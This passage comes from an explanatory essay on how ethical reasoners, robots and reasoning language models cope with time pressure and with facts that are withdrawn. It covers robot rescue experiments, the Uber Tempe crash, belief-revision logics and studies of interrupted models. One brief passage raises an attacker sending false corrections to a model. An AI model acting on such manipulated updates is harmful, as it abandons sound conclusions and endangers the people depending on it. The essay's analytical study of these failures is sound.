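Schut and Wooldridge ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps on a 20-by-20 grid. When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one until the world advanced about 28 steps for each move the agent made. The cautious agent did better at faster rates. At the crossover, their settings produced a new hole roughly every five agent moves. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate of change.

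The agents' ranking changed when planning took time. If each plan takes four time steps, a cautious agent plans for four steps before every move and makes only 20 moves in 100 steps, while a bold agent with ten-move plans makes about 71. The cautious agent's performance fell the most. The adaptive agent now scored about the same as the bold one, with far fewer moves. It also abandoned its plans sooner than when planning took no time, because more could have changed while it was planning.

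These agents were collecting points, and their actions had no moral significance. The finding applies to an ethical reasoner only to the extent that its analysis is slow, its world changes and delay makes the outcome worse. Under those conditions, constant reconsideration is a poor policy. Schut and Wooldridge also gave their adaptive agent the rates at which holes appear and disappear, and kept those rates fixed, whereas a drone in trouble would have to estimate them.

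### A robot with two others to save

One experiment put an explicit ethical reasoner in a situation that kept changing. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested the first of the Bristol consequence engines on small wheeled robots called e-pucks. The ethical robot, A, had to cross an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres to reach a goal. The arena contained a virtual "hole" 60 centimetres square. Other e-pucks stood in for people. They could avoid obstacles but had no information about the hole, and they headed straight for it.

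Robot A's engine repeated its simulations of the available actions every half second. The simulator ran on a laptop linked to the robot at about 600 times real speed, so in each half second it could simulate 300 seconds, enough to test about 30 actions for 10 seconds each. The engine then applied a rule modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. If every action left the "human" equally safe, A chose what was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the action with the least dangerous outcome for the human, even at some risk to itself.

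With one robot to protect, A succeeded in every run. It left its course and drove towards the other robot, which then turned away from the hole to avoid a collision. With two robots starting at equal distances from the hole, A saved one of them in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

A had enough time to save one. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, studied the videos and found that A sometimes dithered. It started towards one robot, almost immediately detected the danger to the other, and changed direction. In one run that the researchers show in stills, A had detected both dangers by 5.7 seconds and could no longer save either robot by 10.5 seconds. The engine would have run nine or ten times between those two points.

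A dithered because the engine kept no memory of its earlier choices. It started afresh every half second, and when the two dangers were almost equal, a tiny shift in position could reverse the ranking. It gave no separate weight to the time A had already spent driving towards one robot. Old information was not the cause, since the endangered robots covered about 7 centimetres per second and A's information about their positions was never more than a few centimetres out.

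The successes depended a good deal on chance. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first, and A set off to rescue it before the engine detected danger to the other. If A finished the first rescue quickly, it occasionally had time for the second.

Yet starting afresh also had a benefit. The engine assumed that the other robots would keep moving in a straight line at constant speed, which real robots don't do. Frequent new simulations corrected this error as A came closer, which helped A succeed every time when there was only one robot to protect. If the engine had decided after the first simulation, it would have relied on a prediction that grew steadily worse.

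The experiment had only 33 runs, so the true rate of total failure in this arena could plausibly lie anywhere between about 27 and 59 per cent. The researchers also balanced the two dangers on purpose, and the trials do not show how often real emergencies are so evenly matched. The engine tracked only the other robots, and the rest of its world model was programmed in advance. It would not have reacted to a new obstacle or a second hole.

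### The later version with five options

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, moved the idea to Nao humanoid robots and cut the number of options. Their "ethical layer" ran about once a second and compared at most five destinations: two fixed locations in the arena, either of which the experimenters could declare dangerous, and three points along the expected path of the "human" robot. The layer inferred where the "human" was going from the direction of its gaze, assumed it would walk there in a straight line, and calculated where both robots would end up. It overrode the ethical robot's current goal only if the scores of the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

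In four experiments with one human, the robot behaved as the researchers intended. It kept itself safe when nothing else was at stake, obeyed an order to go somewhere dangerous, and stopped the human from reaching danger even when it had orders to go elsewhere. But the researchers had slowed the human to at most 3 centimetres per second to give the robot more room to intercept. Information that is one second old is harmless at that speed, but a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers nearly 14 metres in that time.

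Vanderelst and Winfield then added a second human and sent the two towards different dangers. They say a reasonable rescuer would go first to the person closest to danger and then try to reach the other. Their robot instead saved the slower human, who was farther from danger, which they had not foreseen. The layer searched for the single action with the best predicted result, so it never evaluated a plan to make two rescues in order of urgency.

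The scoring may have contributed, because it depends on how far from the danger each person ends up. By the published formula, a person stopped 1 metre away scores 0.999 and one stopped half a metre away scores 0.92. Both are safe, but the rescue that leaves more room scores higher.

Vanderelst and Winfield do not report dithering, but their design included nothing specifically to prevent it. The threshold of 0.2 applies to the difference between the best and worst options, regardless of what the robot is already doing. When the two humans had the same programmed speed, small random differences decided which one the robot tried to save.

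### Would a commitment rule be enough?

A simple rule might prevent dithering. A reader of Winfield's blog quoted a passage from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* in which a robot facing two equal harms picks one at random and sticks to its choice. Since robot A had time for one rescue, such a rule would probably have turned many of the 14 total failures into partial successes. Winfield and colleagues considered adding a rule for choosing between the two robots but decided against it because they thought ethics, rather than engineering, should determine the rule.

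The philosopher Michael Bratman defends commitment on more general grounds. He argues that agents who have limited resources and need to coordinate with others are right to resist reconsidering their intentions, often out of habit and without deliberating. He judges these habits partly by their consequences. He limits the argument to avoid something like "rule-worship", which means following a generally useful rule even when breaking it would plainly be better.

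A robot with a strict commitment rule would have that fault. Suppose A commits to rescuing one robot for 5 seconds, and changes that ought to alter its choice occur at a rate of 0.1 per second. The probability that it ignores at least one is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39 per cent. For example, someone might pull the first robot to safety, and A would still drive towards it while the second fell into the hole. With one such change every 100 seconds, the probability is only 5 per cent, and commitment looks much more attractive.

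A less rigid rule lets the machine switch if the alternative is better by some margin. Say A is heading for a robot whose danger it rates at 7 out of 10, while its rating for the other varies between 6 and 8. Without a margin, A turns round every time the second rating crosses 7. With a margin of 3, it keeps going, but still switches if the first robot is rescued and that robot's rating falls to 0. However, it would also keep going if the second rating rose to 9 and stayed there, which might be a real emergency.

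No setting of the margin removes both errors, and choosing a setting involves a moral judgement about how much greater the danger to a second person must be before a rescuer abandons the first. An engineer who sets the margin to 3 because the robot then drives smoothly has made that judgement without noticing it. Winfield and colleagues' reason for leaving out a tie-breaking rule also applies here.

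A better compromise, suggested by Milou's software, is to commit to a plan but keep checking the facts it depends on. Milou's navigation system checks its plan ten times a second, while the system that chooses between goals runs every two seconds. Similarly, a drone that had chosen the car park could stop comparing sites and check only whether people had entered it, which takes far less computation than a full analysis. The drone would then detect the coach, but not that the playing field had since emptied and become the safer site. Somebody also has to work out which facts each decision depends on, and Schut and Wooldridge observe of one such monitoring method that this depends heavily on the domain. A list of these facts would also be useful if one of them turned out never to have been true.

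In principle the machine could calculate the best moment to stop deliberating in each emergency. Russell and Subramanian point out that this calculation also takes time and is often harder than the original problem. They propose "bounded optimality" instead, which means choosing the program that does best overall on the available hardware in the environment where it will run. By that standard a commitment rule can be the right one even though it sometimes leads to a worse rescue. The right rule also depends on the environment. A delivery drone over farmland at dawn should probably commit early and hold its course, but over a school at the end of the day it would need to keep checking almost until it touched the ground.

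## What goes wrong when a fact is withdrawn?

The drone's picture of the car park was accurate until the coach arrived. A machine can also reason from something that was false all along. Suppose the falling drone is considering a building site. The town's register of building works lists the site as fenced, so the drone infers that nobody is there, that it therefore owes nobody a warning, and that it can leave its siren off. Its operator then tells it that the register entry was for the plot next door. The site itself has not changed. The fence report is a withdrawn fact, meaning something the system accepted as true and reasoned from, then learned was false or unsupported.

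Logicians distinguish changes in the world from corrections to beliefs about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) recommends saying that an agent "updates" its beliefs when the world has changed and "revises" them when it gets new information about a world that has not. Suppose a woman knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If a friend tells her that there is a book, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If the friend says instead that someone has just put a book there, she should not conclude this, because the magazine may be lying beside it.

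In 1992, Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed handling this by attaching a time to each statement. The coach makes "the car park is half empty" false from second 5 onwards but leaves it true at second 0. The correction about the fence applies to every moment, including past ones. If the drone has already flown low over the site in silence, it may have failed to warn someone.

The correction also doesn't show that the site is open, since there may be a fence that nobody registered. The drone should therefore treat it as unknown whether the site is fenced and whether people are there.

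### Conclusions without their reasons

In a step-wise procedure, each stage passes its results to the next. By the time the correction arrives, the drone might hold these five beliefs.

| Belief | Source | What to do when the fence report goes |
|---|---|---|
| The site is fenced | Town register | Give it up |
| Nobody is there | Inferred from the fence | Give it up |
| No warning is owed | Inferred from nobody being there | Give it up |
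| The ground is level | Laser scan | Keep it |
| The wind is from the west | Wind sensor | Keep it |

A program that passes on only its conclusions stores beliefs without their sources, so it cannot identify which ones to remove. If it deletes only the fence report, "nobody is there" remains as though the drone had observed it, and the drone lands without a warning. If it deletes everything and starts again, it loses time. If the drone has drawn 200 conclusions at 50 milliseconds each, and only two depended on the fence report, starting again takes 10 seconds, while reconsidering those two takes a tenth of a second.

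Examining the conclusions more carefully would not help, as another of the encyclopedia's examples shows. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe has separate grounds for each belief, while Bob expects Smith to vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. Both then learn that the party will oppose the subsidy. Abe should still expect Smith to vote for it, but Bob should now expect her not to. They started with the same conclusions and should end with different ones, so no method that considers only the conclusions can be right for both. Similarly, a drone that had checked the site with a thermal camera should keep the conclusion that nobody is there, while one that relied on the fence should drop it.

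### The Tempe collision

A machine can also discard too much when a fact is withdrawn. A test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group did this in the seconds before it struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018. Its software detected objects, predicted their paths and planned the car's movements, but ran no ethical procedure. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the main source here.

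The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains how the software predicted movement. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and usually assigned it a goal based on that classification. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along the lane. The software then predicted the object's path from this goal and from its tracking history, the record of its past positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. It gave objects classified as "other" no goal and treated them as stationary.

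The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its radar first detected her. The classifications after that came from its lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
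| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; holds back braking for one second |
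| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | No change | No change | Operator takes the wheel at 39 miles per hour |

The woman was on foot throughout, so the changes of label were attempts to correct a mistake. A new label was a good reason to drop the goal that went with the old one, but not her earlier positions, which the sensors had measured and which did not depend on what she was. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved about 3.6 metres sideways between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact. That is roughly the width of a traffic lane, and a bicycle travelling along its lane does not move sideways that far.

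Keeping her past positions might not have been enough. The software never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's velocity, but only while it classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and began what Uber called "action suppression". For one second it held back braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and it did not alert the operator. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

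The car covered about 19 metres during that second, but the delay does not fully explain why it failed to brake. Uber had designed the software to brake hard in an emergency only if this would prevent the collision, and by the time the delay began, braking within the design limits could no longer prevent it. Without the delay, the car would have sounded its alert and planned its gradual slowdown one second earlier. Even if the design had allowed hard braking just to soften the impact, the car could not have reached full braking force in time. Deceleration was limited to 7 metres per second squared and could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds when only 1.2 remained.

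According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator was looking at a video streaming on her phone instead of watching the road. An attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds after the car first detected the pedestrian. Contributing factors included Uber's poor safety management, the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

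Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when the object was reclassified, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake in an emergency without the delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision. The simulation included all these changes and others, so it does not show how much keeping the history helped. The case shows that a real machine on a public road discarded sound evidence along with a mistaken label. But it is a single case involving perception software, and an ethical reasoner might make this mistake more often, less often or not at all.

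### Conclusions that new information can cancel

In classical logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion that already follows. Logicians call this property monotony, and much everyday reasoning lacks it. In the standard example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then takes this back on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Reasoning is non-monotonic when new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* attributes much of the intense study of such reasoning in the past forty years to interest from artificial intelligence.

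Withdrawing the fence report is easy to handle in classical logic, because any proof that used the report as a premise fails without it. The drone's rule that fenced sites are empty is a bigger problem, because in classical logic it allows no exceptions, so a single night watchman would make it false. The drone needs a defeasible rule, one that holds unless an exception applies, such as "fenced sites are normally empty".

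An argument based on such a rule can fail in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) distinguishes a "rebut", which establishes that the conclusion is false, from an "undercut", which establishes only that the premises do not support it. If an object looks red, that is a reason to think it is red, but learning that it stands under a red lamp undercuts this reason without proving that it is another colour. A camera image of a person on the building site would rebut "nobody is there". On a Sunday morning, learning that a night shift works behind the fence every evening would undercut the inference if the drone did not know whether the shift was over. When the fence report is withdrawn, the argument loses its premise, and the drone again has no evidence either way.

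What the drone does next depends on how its designers wrote the rule about warnings. Many programs treat a statement as false if they cannot prove it. A travel agent does the same when she finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in her database and tells the customer there isn't one. This works if the database is complete. If the drone's rule is "give no warning unless you can establish that someone is there", the siren stays off after the drone loses the fence report, even if it never pointed a camera at the site. If the rule is "give a warning unless you can establish that nobody is there", the drone sounds the siren. The two rules give the same result whenever the drone knows whether the site is empty, so a designer who tested only such cases would not notice the difference.

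### Keeping a record of reasons

To retract the right conclusions, a program can store the reasons for each one. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes algorithms that record these reasons and use them to keep a program's beliefs consistent and well founded. In Doyle's 1979 version, every belief is either "in", meaning that the program currently accepts it, or "out". A justification for a belief lists the other beliefs that must be in and any that must be out. For example, "nobody is there" might require "the site is fenced" to be in and "a night shift is working" to be out.

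When the fence report goes, a system of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. It marks "the site is fenced" as out, because the register entry was its only justification.
2. It finds every belief with a justification that mentions the fence, and provisionally marks "nobody is there" as out.
3. It follows the links onwards and provisionally marks "no warning is owed" as out.
4. It checks whether any of these beliefs has another justification that still holds. If a thermal camera also found the site empty, "nobody is there" comes back in, followed by "no warning is owed".

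The level ground and the west wind stay in throughout, because no link connects them to the fence.

The provisional marking prevents beliefs from supporting each other in a circle. Suppose the drone had inferred from the empty site that the gate was locked, and also had a rule that a locked gate indicates an empty site. If the program checked only whether each belief had some support, the two would continue to justify each other after the fence report was withdrawn. Doyle's requirement that beliefs be well founded rules this out, because a chain of reasons can't lead back to the belief it supports.

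If the drone runs into a contradiction, it can also use the records to trace the links back to the assumptions responsible and reconsider only those. In a later paper, Doyle pointed out that the items in such a system can include mental structures other than beliefs, so a designer could link a duty to the facts that give rise to it, or a flight plan to the duties it is meant to fulfil. Language models that reason in text do not automatically keep a separate record of such links.

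A truth maintenance system can withdraw a belief, but it can't undo what an autonomous system has already done because of that belief. If a mistaken belief has kept the siren silent for six seconds when the correction arrives, the people on the site have already lost six seconds in which to move.

### Rules that hold by default

A truth maintenance system keeps track of reasons that some other part of the program supplies. Default logic describes which conclusions a set of defeasible rules supports in the first place. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed it for reasoning about situations that a program knows only in part, and regarded default conclusions as beliefs that later observations might overturn. A default rule has the form

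(*A* : *B*) / *C*

This means that if *A* is known and nothing the program accepts contradicts *B*, the program may conclude *C*. The drone's two rules could be

(fenced : nobody there) / nobody there

(nobody there : no warning owed) / no warning owed

If the drone knows that the site is fenced, it can apply the first rule and then the second. Without the fence report, neither rule applies, and the drone can no longer draw either conclusion. If the fence report still holds but the camera shows a person, "nobody there" contradicts a known fact, so the first rule is blocked and the second lacks its premise.

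Logicians call a set of conclusions that fits the rules in this way an extension, and some sets of rules have more than one. Suppose lit sites are normally occupied and this site is both fenced and lit. In one extension nobody is there, and in the other somebody is. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever holds in at least one extension, while a sceptical reasoner accepts only what holds in all of them. A sceptical drone would therefore conclude nothing about whether the site is occupied. If its rule required a warning unless the site was known to be empty, it would sound its siren. Some badly designed sets of rules have no extension, but this cannot happen if every rule, like the drone's two, concludes exactly what it assumes to be consistent.

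The philosopher John Horty discussed a similar choice, which arises when conflicting arguments lead to the same further conclusion. For example, Richard Nixon's Quaker faith suggests that he was a dove and his party suggests that he was a hawk, but either would suggest that he was political. Horty would let a reasoner accept such a conclusion only when drawing it is valuable compared with the harm of being wrong. By that standard, a drone should be less ready to accept such a conclusion above a town than above an empty field.

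### Choosing what to give up

The operator told the drone which belief was wrong, but often a machine learns only that at least one of its beliefs must be wrong. Suppose the drone believes that the site is fenced and that, if it is fenced, nobody is there. Its camera then shows a person at the site. The drone can restore consistency by giving up either belief, and its record of reasons will trace the contradiction to both.

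*On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) sets out a general theory of such choices, now called the AGM model after their initials. It has three operations. Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing. Contraction removes a belief, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it. Revision adds a belief and removes whatever contradicts it. To revise its beliefs with "somebody is there", the drone first uses contraction to remove "nobody is there", then expansion to add the new belief.

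Contraction starts from the largest sets of existing beliefs that do not imply the unwanted one. The drone has two such sets, one containing only the belief about the fence and the other only the rule. A selection function picks the best set or sets, and the drone keeps only the beliefs that all the chosen sets share, so if the function picks both sets, the drone keeps neither belief.

Gärdenfors suggested ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and giving up the least useful first. This usually favours general laws over particular facts, so the drone would give up its belief that the site is fenced and keep the rule "if a site is fenced, nobody is there". That may be reasonable for a scientist, but this rule is not a law of nature. A drone that keeps it will rely on it again at the next site, so whoever sets the ranking is also deciding which mistakes the drone is likely to repeat.

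The original theory also handles discredited sources poorly. Its Recovery postulate requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restore everything the agent believed before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend reveals that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had a child, but then learns from a reliable source that she did have one. Under Recovery, the reader would have to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for this came from a novel. Later versions of the theory avoid this problem by storing only basic beliefs and deriving the others when needed.

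The AGM postulates also do not protect unrelated beliefs. An agent would satisfy the postulates for revision even if it responded to every contradiction by forgetting everything except the new information and its consequences. The postulates would therefore not have ruled out the loss of the tracking history in Tempe. Parikh and others have since added conditions that divide beliefs into unrelated groups and confine each revision to the groups it concerns.

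### Ethical reasoners that can retract

Defeasible rules are a natural choice for machine ethics because moral rules usually have exceptions, and a designer can write in the known ones beforehand. In "Prospects for a Kantian Machine" (2006), the philosopher Thomas Powers considered whether a computer could apply Immanuel Kant's test, which permits people to act only on a personal rule, or maxim, that they could will everyone to follow. A computer can check whether a maxim contradicts itself when everyone adopts it, but most maxims contradict something only in combination with background knowledge. For example, a world in which everyone makes false promises is impossible only if people stop believing promises that nobody keeps. Much of this knowledge consists of generalisations with exceptions. Powers proposed representing it with non-monotonic logic, including Reiter's, but he did not build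 the machine.

A withdrawn fact could affect either whether a maxim applies or whether it passes the machine's test. Withdrawing the fence report would affect whether the maxim "leave the siren off over empty sites" applied to this site, but not the verdict on the maxim. If, in testing the maxim, the machine had relied on a false generalisation about how people behave, it would need to test the maxim again.

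Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) treats a fact as a reason for a conclusion if an accepted default rule leads from one to the other. A stronger reason can outweigh it, and a further reason can exclude it from consideration. For example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch is a reason to go, but a drowning child on the way is a stronger reason to stop. If the agent then learns that the "child" was a floating coat, the reason to stop disappears, and the promise, which remained a reason throughout, again settles what to do. A step-wise procedure that had recorded only "do not go to lunch" would have no record of the reason to go.

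Dennis and del Olmo went further towards a working system in "A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning" (2021). Defeasible logics are simpler formalisms that typically combine strict rules, rules with exceptions, and a ranking for resolving conflicts between rules. If "fenced sites are empty" ranked below "lit sites are occupied", the reasoner would conclude that a fenced and lit site was occupied. If the report of the lights were withdrawn, it would conclude that the site was empty. An implementation is evidence that such a reasoner can run, but a drone's designer would also need to know how long each retraction takes.

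*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) applies similar ideas to a robot's values. When no plan satisfies all of them, the robot can "contract" its values, temporarily setting some aside until the rest are compatible. If it must choose between "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", it drops one value either way, so the number of values dropped can't settle the choice. Grandi and colleagues therefore rank values in groups, so that the door matters only when plans do equally well on the values above it. The framework assumes that the robot knows its environment and that its actions have predictable results, so it covers conflicts between values but not a fact that turns out to be false.

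The AGM model grew partly out of attempts to formalise changes in legal codes. Repealing a law resembles a change in the world, because the law was valid until its repeal. Annulling a law resembles withdrawing a fact, because a court may treat the law as though it had never been in force. In 2010, Governatori and Rotolo added explicit times to their model of legislation to deal with such retroactive effects. An ethical reasoner that took its duties from a rulebook would need something similar if its operator could correct the rulebook while the system was operating.

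### The cost of revising

Revising a set of beliefs is computationally hard in general. In 1992 Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob showed that, for many standard methods, deciding what follows from the revised set is even harder than the NP-complete problems, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. Gottlob obtained similar results for default logic the same year. Reiter's definition gives no step-by-step way to construct an extension, so a program must in effect guess one and check it, and the check can itself be a hard logical problem.

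The number of choices can also grow exponentially, as it did with combinations of actions. If the drone must give up one report from each of 20 contradictory pairs, it has about a million ways to do so. On this view, a drone that is too slow to finish its ethical analysis is also too slow to revise it.

The objection is strongest when the machine has to find out which belief is false. When a correction names the false fact, as the operator's did, the program can follow the recorded links, and the work grows with the number of links it follows. Doyle presented this incremental updating as efficient. But if beliefs depend on the absence of other beliefs and these dependencies form loops, finding a consistent assignment of "in" and "out" is NP-complete, as Charles Elkan showed in 1990. A designer can avoid this by not allowing such loops.

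Designers can also choose a logic that limits what the rules can express but is faster to compute. In 2001 Michael Maher proved that a program can compute all the conclusions of a basic form of defeasible logic in time proportional to the size of the rulebook. If a rulebook of 1,000 rules took 10 milliseconds, one of 10,000 would take about 100, and the drone could recompute everything after each correction. The tractable logic of obligations that Governatori and colleagues studied belongs to the same family and also limits what the rules can express.

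Dividing beliefs into unrelated groups saves time too. Twenty beliefs have 2²⁰ subsets, but if they fall into five unrelated groups of four, the program can examine each group's 16 subsets separately, for a total of 80. Reiter argued in *On Reasoning by Default* that some defaults even have computational advantages over the same knowledge written in classical logic. For example, a database of 100 airports and 300 direct routes can list only the 300 and treat the other 9,600 possible routes as non-existent by default.

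A record of reasons saves less time when more conclusions depend on the withdrawn fact. Only two of the drone's 200 conclusions depended on the fence, so it had to reconsider just those two. If its satellite position turned out to have been wrong from the start, it might have to reconsider 180 conclusions, because almost all its conclusions about the ground below depended on that position. That would take 9 seconds, barely less than the 10 seconds needed to start again.

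## Do language models that reason step by step have the same trouble?

The reasoners described so far search through options or apply rules that people wrote for them. Many newer software agents instead run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. As in a classroom procedure, the answer comes at the end, and the question normally doesn't change while the model is reasoning.

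Writing a trace takes time. Wen and colleagues, in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, measured about 0.047 seconds per token on DeepSeek's service. At that speed, the falling drone could produce about 170 tokens, or perhaps 130 words, in its 8 seconds, while a trace of 8,000 tokens would take more than six minutes. Other models are faster, but the drone would need one nearly fifty times as fast to finish such a trace before it lands.

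Researchers have tested how these models perform when time is short or the facts change. Almost all of these tests use mathematics, programming or games, so the results apply to ethical reasoning only by analogy.

### Stop, hurry up, or here is a correction

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models while they reasoned through school word problems, competition mathematics and programming exercises. The main results cover three models that anyone can download: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. For each problem, the researchers first let the model finish to measure the length of its full reasoning trace. They then cut the trace at a point between 10 and 90 per cent of that length, inserted a message, and let the model continue.

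One message told the model to stop and answer. Accuracy generally rose with the share of the trace the model had written, so these models behaved almost like anytime algorithms, which always have an answer ready and tend to improve it as they run. Unlike the drone with its five stages, a language model can produce some answer from whatever text it has. Stopping early reduced accuracy most on problems of medium difficulty. It did little harm on the easiest problems, and the models often got the hardest ones wrong even with a full trace.

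But the models sometimes kept reasoning inside their answers, which Wu and colleagues call leakage. After an early cut on a hard problem, answers were sometimes ten times as long as usual. In one programming task, the model filled its code comments, which the computer ignores, with long reasoning about which roads on a map were essential, and wrote more than once that it was stuck. The researchers measured leakage by answer length and did not report what share of errors it accounted for. For a machine with a deadline, the extra length is itself a failure because it makes the answer late.

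Sometimes the reasoning came after the answer. In one problem, Chris is 4, Ben is "two times older" than Chris, and Caroline is "three times older" than Ben. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had to answer at once and gave Caroline's age as 12, which a machine acting on the first answer would have used. The model then explained its answer step by step and arrived at 24.

A second message asked the model to hurry but let it keep reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed on easy problems and fell by up to 30 per cent on hard ones. The main cause was what the researchers call panic, in which the model ends its reasoning almost immediately and gives a wrong answer. The term describes the output and doesn't imply feelings. When the request came 30 per cent of the way through the model's reasoning, panic accounted for over 90 per cent of the new errors. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B had correctly counted 115 winning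 lottery draws, only one of which won the grand prize, so the correct probability was 1/115. Told to hurry, it ended its reasoning, divided 1/210 by 115/210, and wrote 1/105.

The larger model panicked more often: GPT-OSS-120B did so in 53 per cent of cases, against 31 per cent for the smaller version. Urgent wording also affects uninterrupted models. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), nearly all the models tested wrote less when the prompt said that time was short.

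The third message corrected the problem by reversing a change the researchers had made beforehand, such as giving two sides of a triangle as 10 units instead of 8. A model could therefore get the right answer only by using the correction. The altered value is a withdrawn fact, like the drone's fence report. Performance fell by up to 60 per cent when the correction came late.

Roughly 80 per cent of the errors after a correction at the 30 per cent mark involved "self-doubt", in which the model questions whether the correction is right and continues with its original reasoning. This happened even though the instructions had said corrections might come. Self-doubt was more common in mathematics than in programming, and rare in GPT-OSS. The researchers used another language model to label these cases, and its labels matched their judgement on 88 per cent of a sample of 50.

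Late corrections do harm plausibly because most of the trace by then depends on the old fact. The model lacks the links between facts and conclusions that a truth maintenance system records, so it has to work out again what the correction affects.

Wu and colleagues found a partial fix, which they call prompt guidance. After the correction, they inserted a few sentences, written as if by the model, saying that it had verified the update and needed to revise its reasoning. This removed the problem on the two easier mathematics sets and reduced it on the hardest. Performance on programming tasks remained fragile, especially for Qwen3. With the guidance, revising usually took less reasoning than starting again. On programming tasks, GPT-OSS never needed more than 110 per cent of its original reasoning, whereas starting again 90 per cent of the way through would have brought the total to 190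 per cent.

The model had verified nothing, so the inserted sentences were not true in the ordinary sense. They worked because every correction in the experiment was genuine. But a drone's operator can be mistaken, and an attacker might deliberately send a false correction. A model that accepts every update would then abandon a sound conclusion, so some doubt is useful. The experiment included no false corrections, so it can't show how much doubt is right.

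### A deadline can discard the best answers

The companies that sell access to the strongest models do not let outsiders edit a reasoning trace partway through, so Wu and colleagues could only imitate the experiment on one commercial model, GPT-5.4-Mini, by having it write its reasoning as part of its answer. All three failures appeared there too. Outsiders can impose a deadline on any model, however, and Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) imposed one on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Late but Valuable*.

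The model had to accept or reject samples in a simulated laboratory. If its answer came late, the system rejected the sample. The researchers scored each answer by how much better it was than rejecting, with 1 point earned for accepting a good sample and 1 lost for accepting a bad one. With 2.1 seconds allowed, the reasoning model's on-time answers gained about 0.05 on average. Its late answers would have gained about 0.25. Answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning would have gained the most, at 0.53, but all of them were late.

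An engineer who measures quality and speed separately will overestimate a machine's performance if its better answers tend to arrive late. Suppose half of the machine's answers are on time and worth 1 point each, while the late half would have been worth 5 points each. The average answer is worth 3 points and half arrive on time, so the engineer expects 1.5 points per decision. The machine gets only 0.5, because the late answers earn nothing.

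Barazandeh and colleagues repeated the test on 300 new cases and found a similar overestimate. They detected no such deadline effect in Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose quick answers were already good. The cases involved choices about samples, not moral choices. If ethical emergencies followed the same pattern, a system would lose its reasoning mostly when its default action was bad.

### Games that do not wait

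Wen and colleagues built three games that keep changing while the model is reasoning, unlike the laboratory samples, which stayed the same. In Freeway the player crosses several lanes of traffic, in Snake it collects apples that soon disappear, and in Overcooked it prepares soup with a partner who acts independently. The game advances each time the model has produced a fixed number of tokens. If no move is ready, the player keeps going in the same direction or, in Overcooked, stands still.

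One study compared DeepSeek's V3, which answers without a long reasoning trace, with its reasoning model R1. It also tested a design called AgileThinker that runs both at once. R1 plans continuously, starting from a snapshot of the game that may be several steps old. Near the end of each step, V3 reads the current state and whatever R1 has written so far, then picks a move without waiting for R1 to finish. A half-written plan often contains something useful, such as a warning that the nearest apple leads into a dead end.

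The table gives the average score over the three games at medium difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tokens per game step | V3 alone (fast) | R1 alone (slow) | AgileThinker (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
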